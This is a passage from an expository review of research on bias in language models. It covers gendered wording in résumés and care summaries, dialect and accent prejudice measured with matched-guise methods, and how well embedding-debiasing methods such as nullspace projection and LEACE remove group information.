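This null result does not show that the problem has gone away. Mao and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. The agency gap that Wan and colleagues found in ChatGPT was about 0.27 standard deviations, assuming they had roughly equal numbers of letters for men and women, so the newer study could easily have missed a gap of that size. In a second null result, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words in German résumés written by models and found no broad difference between men and women.

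Word lists like these can also miss the wording that matters in a particular job. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 care records from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had models summarise them. Google's Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, against 478 for men), as in summaries of women who managed well "despite" their limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure.

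Sentiment scores are a poor substitute for looking at the words. By the usual scores, Gemma described men more negatively than women, but councils allocate care according to need, so the negative wording could help a man get more care. The scores from the two sentiment tools Rickman used were also barely correlated (0.09).

### Loaded wording in what models read

A model can also respond to loaded wording that someone else has chosen. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both. The versions differed in name, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

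The researchers then varied the names and the descriptions separately on 300 résumés with four of the models, each acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight cases, while the man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. The models also wrote warmer, less agentic recommendations for the female versions, mostly because they repeated the tone of the descriptions. A model that summarises an applicant's résumé can therefore pass its loaded wording on to an employer.

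The same wording can have different effects on different people. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acting as recruiters scored women 0.82 points lower out of 10 when the job advert used agentic language than when it used communal language. Men's scores did not change significantly.

The wording of a request can matter, as well as the wording used to describe a candidate or a job. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) of Johns Hopkins University took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists have found to be more common among women: hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. The researchers sent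 both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller open models.

In emails and job applications, the style associated with women generally led to replies with shorter words and easier sentences. GPT-4's replies were also less formal, by about 3 points in emails and 2 in job applications, on a scale where the emails averaged around 60. The evidence on resignation letters was weak because there were only 27 requests. The word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, although the abstract describes the replies as shorter.

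The models might have matched the tone of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this on the grounds that the formality of an email request accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the reply. That is not decisive, since a 3-point gap may also account for very little of the variation. Their result on politeness is better evidence, because GPT-4's replies to the women's-style requests were no more polite even though those requests had at least seven times the density of polite expressions.

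A bigger problem is the quality of the rewrites. Human raters gave the women's-style requests 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones and 4.37 for real requests. Some rewrites also changed the task. In one, the women's version asked for a cover letter that was "more engaging" and brought out the applicant's passion for sailing, which the direct version did not mention. A less formal letter would be a sensible response to the women's version.

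It is also unclear whether gender has anything to do with the effect. When the researchers told GPT-4 to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, the name made no significant difference. They suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, but a model that responds only to hedging would give the same results. It would write plainer drafts for anyone who hedges, and so for women more often if they hedge more. Whether plainer drafts are worse depends on the reader. As a judge, GPT-4 usually did not pick either of two writers as more competent, and when it did, it favoured the direct style by 25 to 11.

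The effect may not extend to tasks with a right answer. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) found that women hedged more than men when asking a model for programming help, but their solutions were about as correct.

### When a loaded word also reports a fact

Many loaded words are also informative, so removing them to reduce bias before a model reads a text can remove facts too. "The patient refused treatment" may sound like a complaint about the patient, and some researchers would class it as stigmatizing language. But it also records that someone offered treatment and that the patient decided against it. If an editor changes it to "The patient did not receive treatment", a later doctor can't tell whether the patient said no or the clinic ran out of time.

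Deleting names and explicitly gendered words from a text can also leave much of the evidence of a person's gender. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), models guessed the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy after the researchers had made these deletions.

A better approach is to separate the facts a loaded word states from the judgement it carries. A researcher can replace the word with a milder one and ask whether either sentence could be true while the other is false. If so, the researcher adds the fact that makes the difference to both versions and checks whether the model still treats them differently.

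In an invented example, a model estimates a 60% chance that a patient will attend her next appointment if she "refused the scan" and a 72% chance if she "declined the scan". The model may have inferred from "refused" that she said no repeatedly. If we add to both versions that she said no twice after a nurse explained the risks, the estimates might become 66% and 70%, which narrows the gap from 12 points to 4. The other 8 points were plausibly due to facts the model inferred from the wording, so the remaining 4 are a better estimate of the effect of connotation.

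This test works well on some of Gemma's summaries. In one pair, the man had "a complex medical history, including type 2 diabetes, dementia, hypothyroidism", and the woman had "a medical history" of the same three conditions. The list already gives the facts, so "complex" adds only emphasis. The test works less well on the résumés. A "technical lead" and a "people manager" do different jobs, which may pay differently, and no added sentence could make the two phrases describe the same work. So part of the salary gap that Keita and colleagues attribute to descriptions could be a reasonable response to the information in them.

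The test also fails when the writer knows more than the text records. A nurse may write "refused" because the patient shouted, and "declined" when the patient calmly gave a reason. A model that has learned this pattern can correctly infer what happened from the verb, even if the note doesn't mention shouting. Adding the facts we know won't remove that inference. We also can't assume that the milder word is neutral, since "declined" may suggest a calm, considered decision that the patient never made.

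With some words, the description can't be separated from the judgement, even in principle. We might distinguish a stingy person from a thrifty one by saying that the stingy person spends less than he should, or is mean to people who depend on him, but "should" and "mean" are evaluations too. Two people who agree about someone's income and everything he bought may still disagree about whether he is stingy.

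## Dialect: judging people by how they write

Readers often draw conclusions about a writer's character from grammar such as "she be working." Unlike the word "stingy," this grammar doesn't describe how the person behaves. Language models have learned to draw such conclusions too.

### Dialects and guises

A dialect is a variety of a language that a regional or social group shares, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. An accent is only the pronunciation. SAE is also a dialect. It has more prestige than AAE because schools, publishers and employers use it, not because its grammar is better.

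AAE follows rules just as SAE does. "She be drinking" means she drinks regularly, and an AAE speaker wouldn't normally say it about someone who is just having a drink now. Speakers can leave out "is" where SAE allows a contraction, so "she's parking" can become "she parking", but they keep it where SAE needs the full word, as in "I know where she is". People who were making mistakes would not keep to patterns like these.

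Many people hear dialects as faulty and treat their speakers worse. In the late 1990s and again a few years later, researchers used different varieties of English to phone American landlords about apartments. Callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income, according to an interview by Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes property managers who let every call go to voicemail, rang back only the White callers, and could then say they had never spoken to the people they turned away.

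Since the 1960s, linguists have measured these judgements with the matched guise technique. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. Some studies use one person for both recordings, which holds the voice constant, and others use different people, which sounds more natural.

### Paired tweets and a log ratio

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) was the founding study of dialect prejudice in language models. It adapted the matched guise technique to these models by giving a model the same content in two dialects and comparing what it predicted about the speaker. The study covered 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

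The researchers mainly used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "be" with "am". The researchers put each tweet into several differently worded prompts, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race.

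The score for an adjective x is an average over the n pairs of tweets:

q(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of ln [P(x after the AAE tweet) / P(x after the SAE tweet)]

Here is the calculation for "lazy" with two pairs and invented probabilities:

| | After AAE | After SAE | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| Pair 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.8 | −0.223 |

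The average of the two logs is 0.235, so q("lazy") = 0.235. A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. Raising e to the power 0.235 gives 1.26, so "lazy" is typically about 1.26 times as probable after the AAE version as after the SAE version.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version with unpaired tweets, 2,000 in each dialect, adding up the probabilities for each dialect before taking the log of the ratio. (With the numbers above, that would be ln(0.010/0.008), or 0.223.) In the paired version, paid annotators wrote the SAE translations, which may be tidier than ordinary tweets, so the results could partly reflect a bias against informal writing. The unpaired tweets are all real, but their topics may differ along with the dialect. The two versions gave broadly the same results, so neither problem is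 likely to explain them entirely.

### A match with the 1930s

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans chose the five words from a list that best described various ethnic groups. Another team repeated the exercise in 2012. The table compares some of the human answers about African Americans with the models' strongest associations.

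| Source | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, with race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, with AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-2, with AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |

To measure the match, the researchers used a score that equals 1 when the two top fives are identical and in the same order. Random rankings of the adjectives averaged 0.16. With paired tweets, the models scored 0.38 against the 1933 list and 0.21 against the 2012 list. (The researchers left GPT-4 out of this calculation because OpenAI did not give access to all the probabilities.)

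The study concludes that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have ever recorded in people. That comparison needs some care because the two lists measure different things. People in the Princeton studies chose words they thought described African Americans. The models' lists contain the words whose probability rose most when the text was in AAE. A word can top such a list and still be very unlikely, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

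The models' match with the 1933 list may also have less to do with 1930s stereotypes than it seems. Hofmann and colleagues report in their supplement that, across the whole list of adjectives, the models tended to link AAE more strongly with less favourable adjectives (a correlation of −0.64). The 2012 participants showed no such pattern. "Musical" and "religious" were in the human top five in all four studies, but neither was in any model's top five for AAE. A model that favoured any negative adjective after AAE text would match the 1933 list best because that list is the harshest. The models therefore seem to have learned a general bias against people who write in AAE, and the evidence that they preserve the specific stereotypes of the 1930s is weaker.

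### Jobs and invented trials

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models were less likely to link AAE speakers with any job. The occupations they linked least with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, and those they linked most with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian.

Sixty-five of the jobs had prestige scores, on a scale from 1 to 9. A job's prestige fell by 7.8 points for each one-point rise in its association score with AAE. The association scores varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a job one standard deviation more associated with AAE was about 0.4 points less prestigious. The association explained 19% of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5 the relationship was much weaker and not statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't test it in GPT-4.

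For the trials, they told each model that someone faced an accusation of an unspecified crime and gave it a tweet as the person's statement. They then compared the probabilities of "acquitted" and "convicted", after adjusting for how likely the model found each word without any tweet. In a second experiment, the person had committed first-degree murder and the model's options were "life" and "death". These are the rates of convictions and death sentences, overall and for some of the individual models:

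| Model | Convictions: AAE, SAE | Death sentences: AAE, SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 68.7%, 62.1% | 27.7%, 22.8% |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 55.8%, 56.0% | 45.7%, 35.6% |
| RoBERTa (larger version) | 63.3%, 44.2% | 42.1%, 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5%, 34.5% | 41.0%, 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8%, 35.3% | 10.5%, 6.2% |

The gaps varied by model. GPT-4's gap in convictions was 14.5 percentage points, more than twice the overall gap, while two of the smaller models gave death sentences more often for SAE. Some of the overall gap in death sentences may come from the content of the tweets. The gap was 8.5 points for the unpaired tweets but 3.0 for the paired ones, which had the same meaning in both dialects.

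These trials were unrealistic because the models had to reach a verdict from tweets that had nothing to do with crime, such as a remark about bad dreams. Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence on purpose to isolate the effect of dialect. The experiment shows which way dialect pushes a decision when there is no other evidence. It doesn't show how often dialect would change a verdict in a case with witnesses and documents, where it might matter only when the evidence was closely balanced.

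The tweets are a better match for hiring. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* gives the example of an employer who uses AI to scan a candidate's social media. That AI would read the same kind of text the experiment used, though it would normally have a résumé as well.

### What sets off the judgement

AAE differs from SAE in several ways. Its speakers are mostly Black, it has low prestige in American institutions, it makes up relatively little of models' training data, and someone who doesn't know its rules may mistake it for bad SAE. Any of these differences could explain why a model judges AAE speakers harshly.

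Hofmann and colleagues tested some of the explanations on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They used a measure called stereotype strength, which is the average q for the adjectives that people chose in 1933 minus the average q for the other adjectives. They first changed a single feature at a time, in very short texts:

| AAE | SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| she be drinking | she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
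| she finna help | she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| she been pulling | she's been pulling | 0.062 |
| she parking | she's parking | 0.058 |
| she ain't walking | she isn't walking | 0.054 |
| chattin | chatting | 0.049 |
| she stay writing | she's usually writing | 0.044 |
| she sing | she sings | 0.013 |

All eight features significantly strengthened the stereotypes. The effects are modest, since even a strength of 0.111 means the stereotypical adjectives gained only about 12% relative to the others. But they add up, and in sentences of 10 to 15 words the average strength rose from 0.029 with one AAE feature to 0.069 with three or more.

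"She sing", the feature that looks most like a learner's mistake, had the weakest effect, while the habitual "be", which is much more distinctive of AAE, had the strongest. If the models were mainly reacting to apparent errors, we would expect something closer to the reverse. An invented error that isn't part of AAE, "he am going", had no effect.

A test with longer texts supports the same conclusion. The researchers added noise to the SAE tweets by randomly changing a quarter of the words, either altering letters or adding, deleting and replacing whole words. The noisy tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the AAE tweets, even though the noisy text was much harder for the models to predict. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the main explanation either. Apparent errors may still account for part of the effect, since the noisy text produced about half of it. Hofmann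 and colleagues point out that some of the random changes, such as deleting "is", reproduce features of AAE.

They also compared AAE with two other dialects, using 226 short stories in each. The stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not significantly different from zero. "Fixin to", a Southern relative of "finna", had less than half the effect of "finna". The researchers conclude that the prejudice isn't against dialects in general. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the measure counts only stereotypes about African Americans. A model could associate Indian English with other negative stereotypes and still score zero.

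Research on German suggests that models may be prejudiced against other dialects too. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, for stereotypes that Germans hold about dialect speakers. Nearly all the models linked dialect text with being careless, closed-minded and uneducated. The effect was again generally stronger than for randomly damaged standard German. Bavarian speakers don't differ from other Germans by race, so a model can be prejudiced against a dialect without any racial association. Race may still add to the effect for AAE, or determine which stereotypes the model applies.

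### Separating race from prestige

Comparing only SAE and AAE can't separate race from prestige, because the two varieties differ in both. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University addressed this problem in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, which won a best paper award at a 2026 conference on AI, ethics and society. The title refers to a story in the Book of Judges in which the victors of a battle made everyone crossing the Jordan say "shibboleth" and killed those whose dialect had no "sh" sound.

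Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, to see whether bias changes as the relationship gets closer. For each judgement, they measured how strongly the model associated the writer with words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable".

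With the two Nigerian varieties, researchers can test whether race or prestige better explains the judgements. If race drives them, models should mark down all three varieties whose speakers are mostly Black. If prestige does, models should mark down AAE and Pidgin but treat Nigerian Standard English more like SAE. The second prediction depends on whose idea of prestige a model has learned, since a variety respected in Lagos may not be respected on American websites.

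Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. This suggests that models don't simply dislike all nonstandard language, because we would then expect the same stereotypes for every dialect, differing only in strength.

The study produced over half a million scores, but they are not all independent. The 260 sets, in four varieties and with ten models and three relationships, make 31,200 combinations, each of which gives scores for many adjectives. The sample size for judging how far the result extends to other sentences is still 260.

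Tests of a model's outputs can reveal this kind of bias if they include enough answers, because the model's probabilities usually determine how often each word appears. If "unreliable" had a probability of 0.10 for one writer and 0.15 for another, we would expect it about 100 times in 1,000 answers about the first and 150 times in 1,000 about the second. In 20 answers about each, we would expect it two and three times, and a tester would probably notice nothing. Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests of outputs will miss the bias because it is in the probabilities and not in the final text, which is slightly too strong.

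A small study suggests that GPT-4 judges Nigerian English unfavorably even though it has prestige in Nigeria, where it is common among the educated elite, in government and in the national news. Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* gave GPT-4 four texts in both Nigerian English and what the study calls Standard English. The model rated the Nigerian versions significantly less professional and described their local features as "informalities" or "errors". Four texts are too few to establish how general this is, and GPT-4 was rating the texts rather than the people who wrote them. But the results fit the suspicion that the model's standard of correct English comes from outside Nigeria.

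### Misreading a dialect and looking down on its speakers

A tenant might write to a housing company, "The heat be going off at night." A model that misinterprets the habitual "be" may treat this as a single failure and tell the tenant to restart the boiler. Another model might correctly interpret the sentence as describing a recurring problem, but rate the tenant as less reliable than one who made the same complaint in SAE. Only the second model shows dialect prejudice, since the first model's error is one of comprehension.

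Poor comprehension of a dialect still harms its speakers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) calls it a "quality-of-service harm" when a system works better for some people than for others. This could affect a very large number of people. When Fleisig, Smith and colleagues wrote *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024), only 15% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, and over a billion people spoke varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Irish English. Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English. According to Kondapally and colleagues' summary, the models treated the varieties differently and gave worse responses when they had trouble understanding the dialect.

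Both models are now out of date. We would expect comprehension to improve most as models get better, but better comprehension need not reduce prejudice. In the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models predicted AAE text better but showed stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers. The models also predicted the noisy tweets much less well than AAE text, yet judged their writers less harshly.

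The two problems can also combine. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research by Deas and colleagues in which models routinely distorted the sentiment of African American text. If a model mistakes a joke for a threat, it may judge the writer as aggressive, which would look like prejudice in a matched guise test. A researcher could check for this by having the model restate each message in SAE and comparing judgements only for the messages it restated correctly. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of prejudice, though the messages a model restates correctly may also be the ones with the fewest dialect features.

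People also seem to judge a speaker's character by dialect. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues describe, listeners heard a Black speaker give an alibi in AAE or SAE. They rated him as less comprehensible, less trustworthy and more criminal when he used AAE.

### Hidden dialects and named ones

Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' judgments were more favorable when the prompt named race than when it only contained dialect. In contrast, Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named a group than when it only implied it.

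The researchers described two writers to a model and asked it to choose between them. In one condition, the description was only a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". In the other, they gave the model a passage from a dialect Wikipedia article and its standard German translation, with no label. They used 350 pairs of passages, 50 for each dialect. The tasks followed Bai and colleagues' two tests. The first used lists of adjectives, and the second asked for decisions, such as which writer should visit the stall for psychiatrists at a careers fair and which should visit the stall for farmworkers. Scores on both tests run from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral.

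The models showed strong bias both when the prompt named the dialect and when they had only the text. For the "uneducated" stereotype in decisions, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 with the dialect named, so about 96% of its choices followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 from the text alone. When the two conditions differed significantly, naming the dialect gave the higher score in 70% of cases for adjectives and 88% for decisions.

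These results contradict Hofmann and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because the two studies named different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, and developers put a lot of effort into stopping models from saying insulting things about races. Bui and colleagues named a way of writing, which they think safety work has largely overlooked. Also, a model that has to pick a farmworker from the label "writes in dialect" can use only what it associates with dialects, whereas a model that reads an article about local geography in dialect can also consider the content.

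Some of those associations are accurate. German dialects are more common in rural areas, so a model that has to guess which writer lives in one has a statistical reason to pick the dialect speaker. That reasoning doesn't justify associating dialect with being "careless". Germans also tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but the models more often called them unfriendly when assigning adjectives. In the decision tasks, however, the models treated dialect speakers as the friendly ones.

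Seeing two tweets side by side may affect a model's ratings as much as being told the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, but had three newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated each tweet either alone or next to its counterpart, with or without a label naming the dialect.

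When given the tweets separately and without labels, the models generally rated the SAE versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Most effects were small or moderate. For "articulation", the average gap between the two versions was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations, and for "determination" it was below 0.2. Showing the two tweets together increased the gaps for most traits, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama that the researchers tried.

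The label made Llama and DeepSeek less biased when the models rated tweets separately, but it made DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini more biased when they rated the tweets side by side. Bui and colleagues also had their models compare two writers, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about one group at a time. In these three studies, naming the group or dialect tended to increase bias when a model was comparing people and reduce it when it wasn't. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a plausible pattern.

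The side-by-side test is harsher than most real comparisons because the two tweets mean the same thing, so a model can distinguish them only by dialect. Two real job applicants would also differ in experience and in what they wrote.

The traits with the largest gaps in Kondapally and colleagues' study were articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which have more to do with writing than with character. The prompts were also about the tweet, not its author. A model that calls AAE "incoherent" wrongly treats a dialect as an error, but that isn't the same as judging the writer to be lazy. Hofmann and colleagues' study provides stronger evidence of prejudice against the person, because its prompts were about the speaker.

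In all these experiments, a model judges somebody whose words it has read, but a chatbot may also treat its own user differently depending on dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías compared two models' answers to 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man and a sales executive. In others, the user wrote the instruction in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, without stating an identity.

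When users said that they were Black, the models declined to answer more often, and their answers were less similar to the Wikipedia text that the researchers used as a reference. When the instruction was in dialect, the models answered more readily and kept slightly closer to the reference, but their answers were more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training teaches models to respond to explicit words for identity but not to the same information conveyed by dialect.

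In the dialect tests, the models may have been responding to casual tone as well as dialect. The researchers used a single instruction for each dialect, which they drafted with the help of a language model. The AAE instruction opened with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the SAE control was a plain command with no greeting. An equally casual SAE instruction would help separate the effects of tone and dialect.

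### Accents in speech

Tweets capture only some of what people notice about a speaker. Models can now listen to recordings, so researchers can run something close to the original matched guise experiment on them. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how models from Google and OpenAI score people in interviews and tests. The models gave higher scores to American and British speakers than to Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script.

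Because the recordings share a script, grammar and content can't explain the gap, but other differences between the recordings might. If different people read the script, their pace, confidence and microphones may differ as well as their accents. Linguists avoid this problem when they have one person perform both accents.

The distinction between comprehension and prejudice also applies to speech. Some systems transcribe a recording and then judge the text. If the transcripts contain more mistakes for Nigerian speakers, those speakers will get lower scores even if the model is not biased against their accent. A model that processes the sound directly can respond to the accent itself. To separate the two causes, a researcher could give the model each recording along with a correct transcript, so that it still receives the accent but has no reason to mistake the words. Giving it only the transcript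 would be a weaker test, because that removes both the accent and the transcription errors. If the gap in scores disappeared, either could have been the cause.

Whether a score is unfair also depends on its purpose. A pronunciation test has to measure pronunciation, but scoring a British accent above a Nigerian one still needs a justification if listeners understand both equally well. Accent is much less relevant in an interview for an accounting job, where two candidates who give the same answer should normally get the same score.

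## Debiasing algorithms: why erasing group information leaves the association

Debiasing algorithms try to stop a model from linking a group with a trait by altering its internal representations or weights to remove information about the group. Computer scientists first developed this approach for word embeddings, and methods for today's language models still use much of the same geometry.

### Subtracting a gender direction

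Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) named their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, after an analogy from word embeddings trained on Google News. To find where the embeddings stored gender, they took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The differences pointed roughly the same way. The researchers took the main direction shared by these differences, scaled to length 1, as the gender direction, g.

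They then removed this direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". For a word vector w, the calculation is:

w′ = w − (w · g)g, then rescale w′ to length 1

The dot product w · g measures how far the word extends along the gender direction. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose "she" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "he" is at (−0.6, 0.8). Their difference is (1.2, 0), so g is (1, 0).

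| Word | Original position | w · g | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | (0, 0.96) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | (0, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

Before debiasing, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Afterward, its similarity to both is 0.8, so by this measure the bias is gone.

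The method also worked on the real embeddings. The share of the top 150 "she–he" analogies that a majority of crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Before the edit, the embeddings completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and afterwards they completed it with "physician". Their scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues identified one drawback of an extra step that made neutral words equally close to both members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, and this step removes that distinction.

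### The stereotype without the direction

In the toy example, "nurse" and "receptionist" end up at the same point, with "captain" on the opposite side. The edit removed the gender coordinate, but the other coordinate still separates the words stereotyped as female from the one stereotyped as male. Someone who knew the stereotype about nurses could correctly guess the one about receptionists.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same problem in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by position alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the direction of a word's bias, and tested it on 4,000 others. They tested the embeddings from Bolukbasi and colleagues and a set that Zhao and colleagues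 had trained from scratch to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

| Embeddings | Clusters match gender: before, after | Classifier accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9%, 92.5% | 98.25%, 88.88% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100%, 85.6% | 98.65%, 96.53% |

Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The edits changed how close each word was to "he" and "she", but left most of the distances between other words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They also think these remaining associations are the more likely source of discrimination. A classifier trained on biased hiring decisions can favour men through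 stereotyped words in their résumés, even if it can't distinguish "he" from "she".

Some of the leftover clustering reflects the words' meanings rather than prejudice. "Nurse" would be near "caregiver" even without gender stereotypes, because both words are about looking after people. The tests also used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the figures for ordinary words would probably be lower. But a classifier can use these associations as a proxy for gender whatever their cause, so Gonen and Goldberg's practical warning still holds.

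### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Ten hand-picked word pairs may miss many of the ways embeddings encode gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces iterative nullspace projection, which uses linear classifiers to find the directions. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its weights define a direction. The researchers trained one to predict gender, removed its direction from every vector, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 35 times.

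It removed much more than the earlier edit. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters no longer matched gender. Learning the directions worked better than picking them by hand. A linear classifier scored 54.4% with ten learned directions removed, compared with 80.7% with ten hand-picked ones removed. However, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. The share of male-biased or female-biased words among a profession's neighbours also still correlated with the profession's original bias, at 0.734 compared with 0.852 before. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection guards against linear classifiers about as well and changes the embeddings less.

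Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly what it takes to defeat a linear classifier in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under the usual kinds of training penalty, if and only if every group has the same average vector. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the group averages, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, that part lies along a single direction.

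Groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose two members of group A have the values −1 and 1 on some coordinate, while both members of group B have 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear classifier fitted in the usual way would give all four people the same score. But squaring the values gives 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. Neural networks can easily learn functions like this.

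*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering group information by using one to decide what to remove. This may block one kind of nonlinear classifier but not another. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier and keep the data useful, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Applying erasure to dialect and connotation

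Gender is an easy case for these methods because it comes with long lists of paired words. To remove a subtler bias by erasure, four things have to be true:

1. Someone can name the concept and supply labelled examples of it.
2. The concept occupies a part of the representation that the method can find.
3. Removing it changes the model's decisions.
4. The information that good decisions need survives.

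Researchers have the examples they need to build an eraser for AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces 17,479 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation by one of Google's Gemini models, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. An eraser built from these pairs would remove the difference between AAE and SAE, but we have no reason to expect it to work for Bavarian or Nigerian Pidgin. Most dialects have no comparable collection.

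Researchers also seem able to locate dialect within a model's internal representation. The same study averaged the difference between models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) for the AAE and SAE versions. Adding this difference to the activations changed how six models continued a text, so it captures something the models use. It may not capture everything about the dialect, since a dialect is a collection of features and some affected the models more than others.

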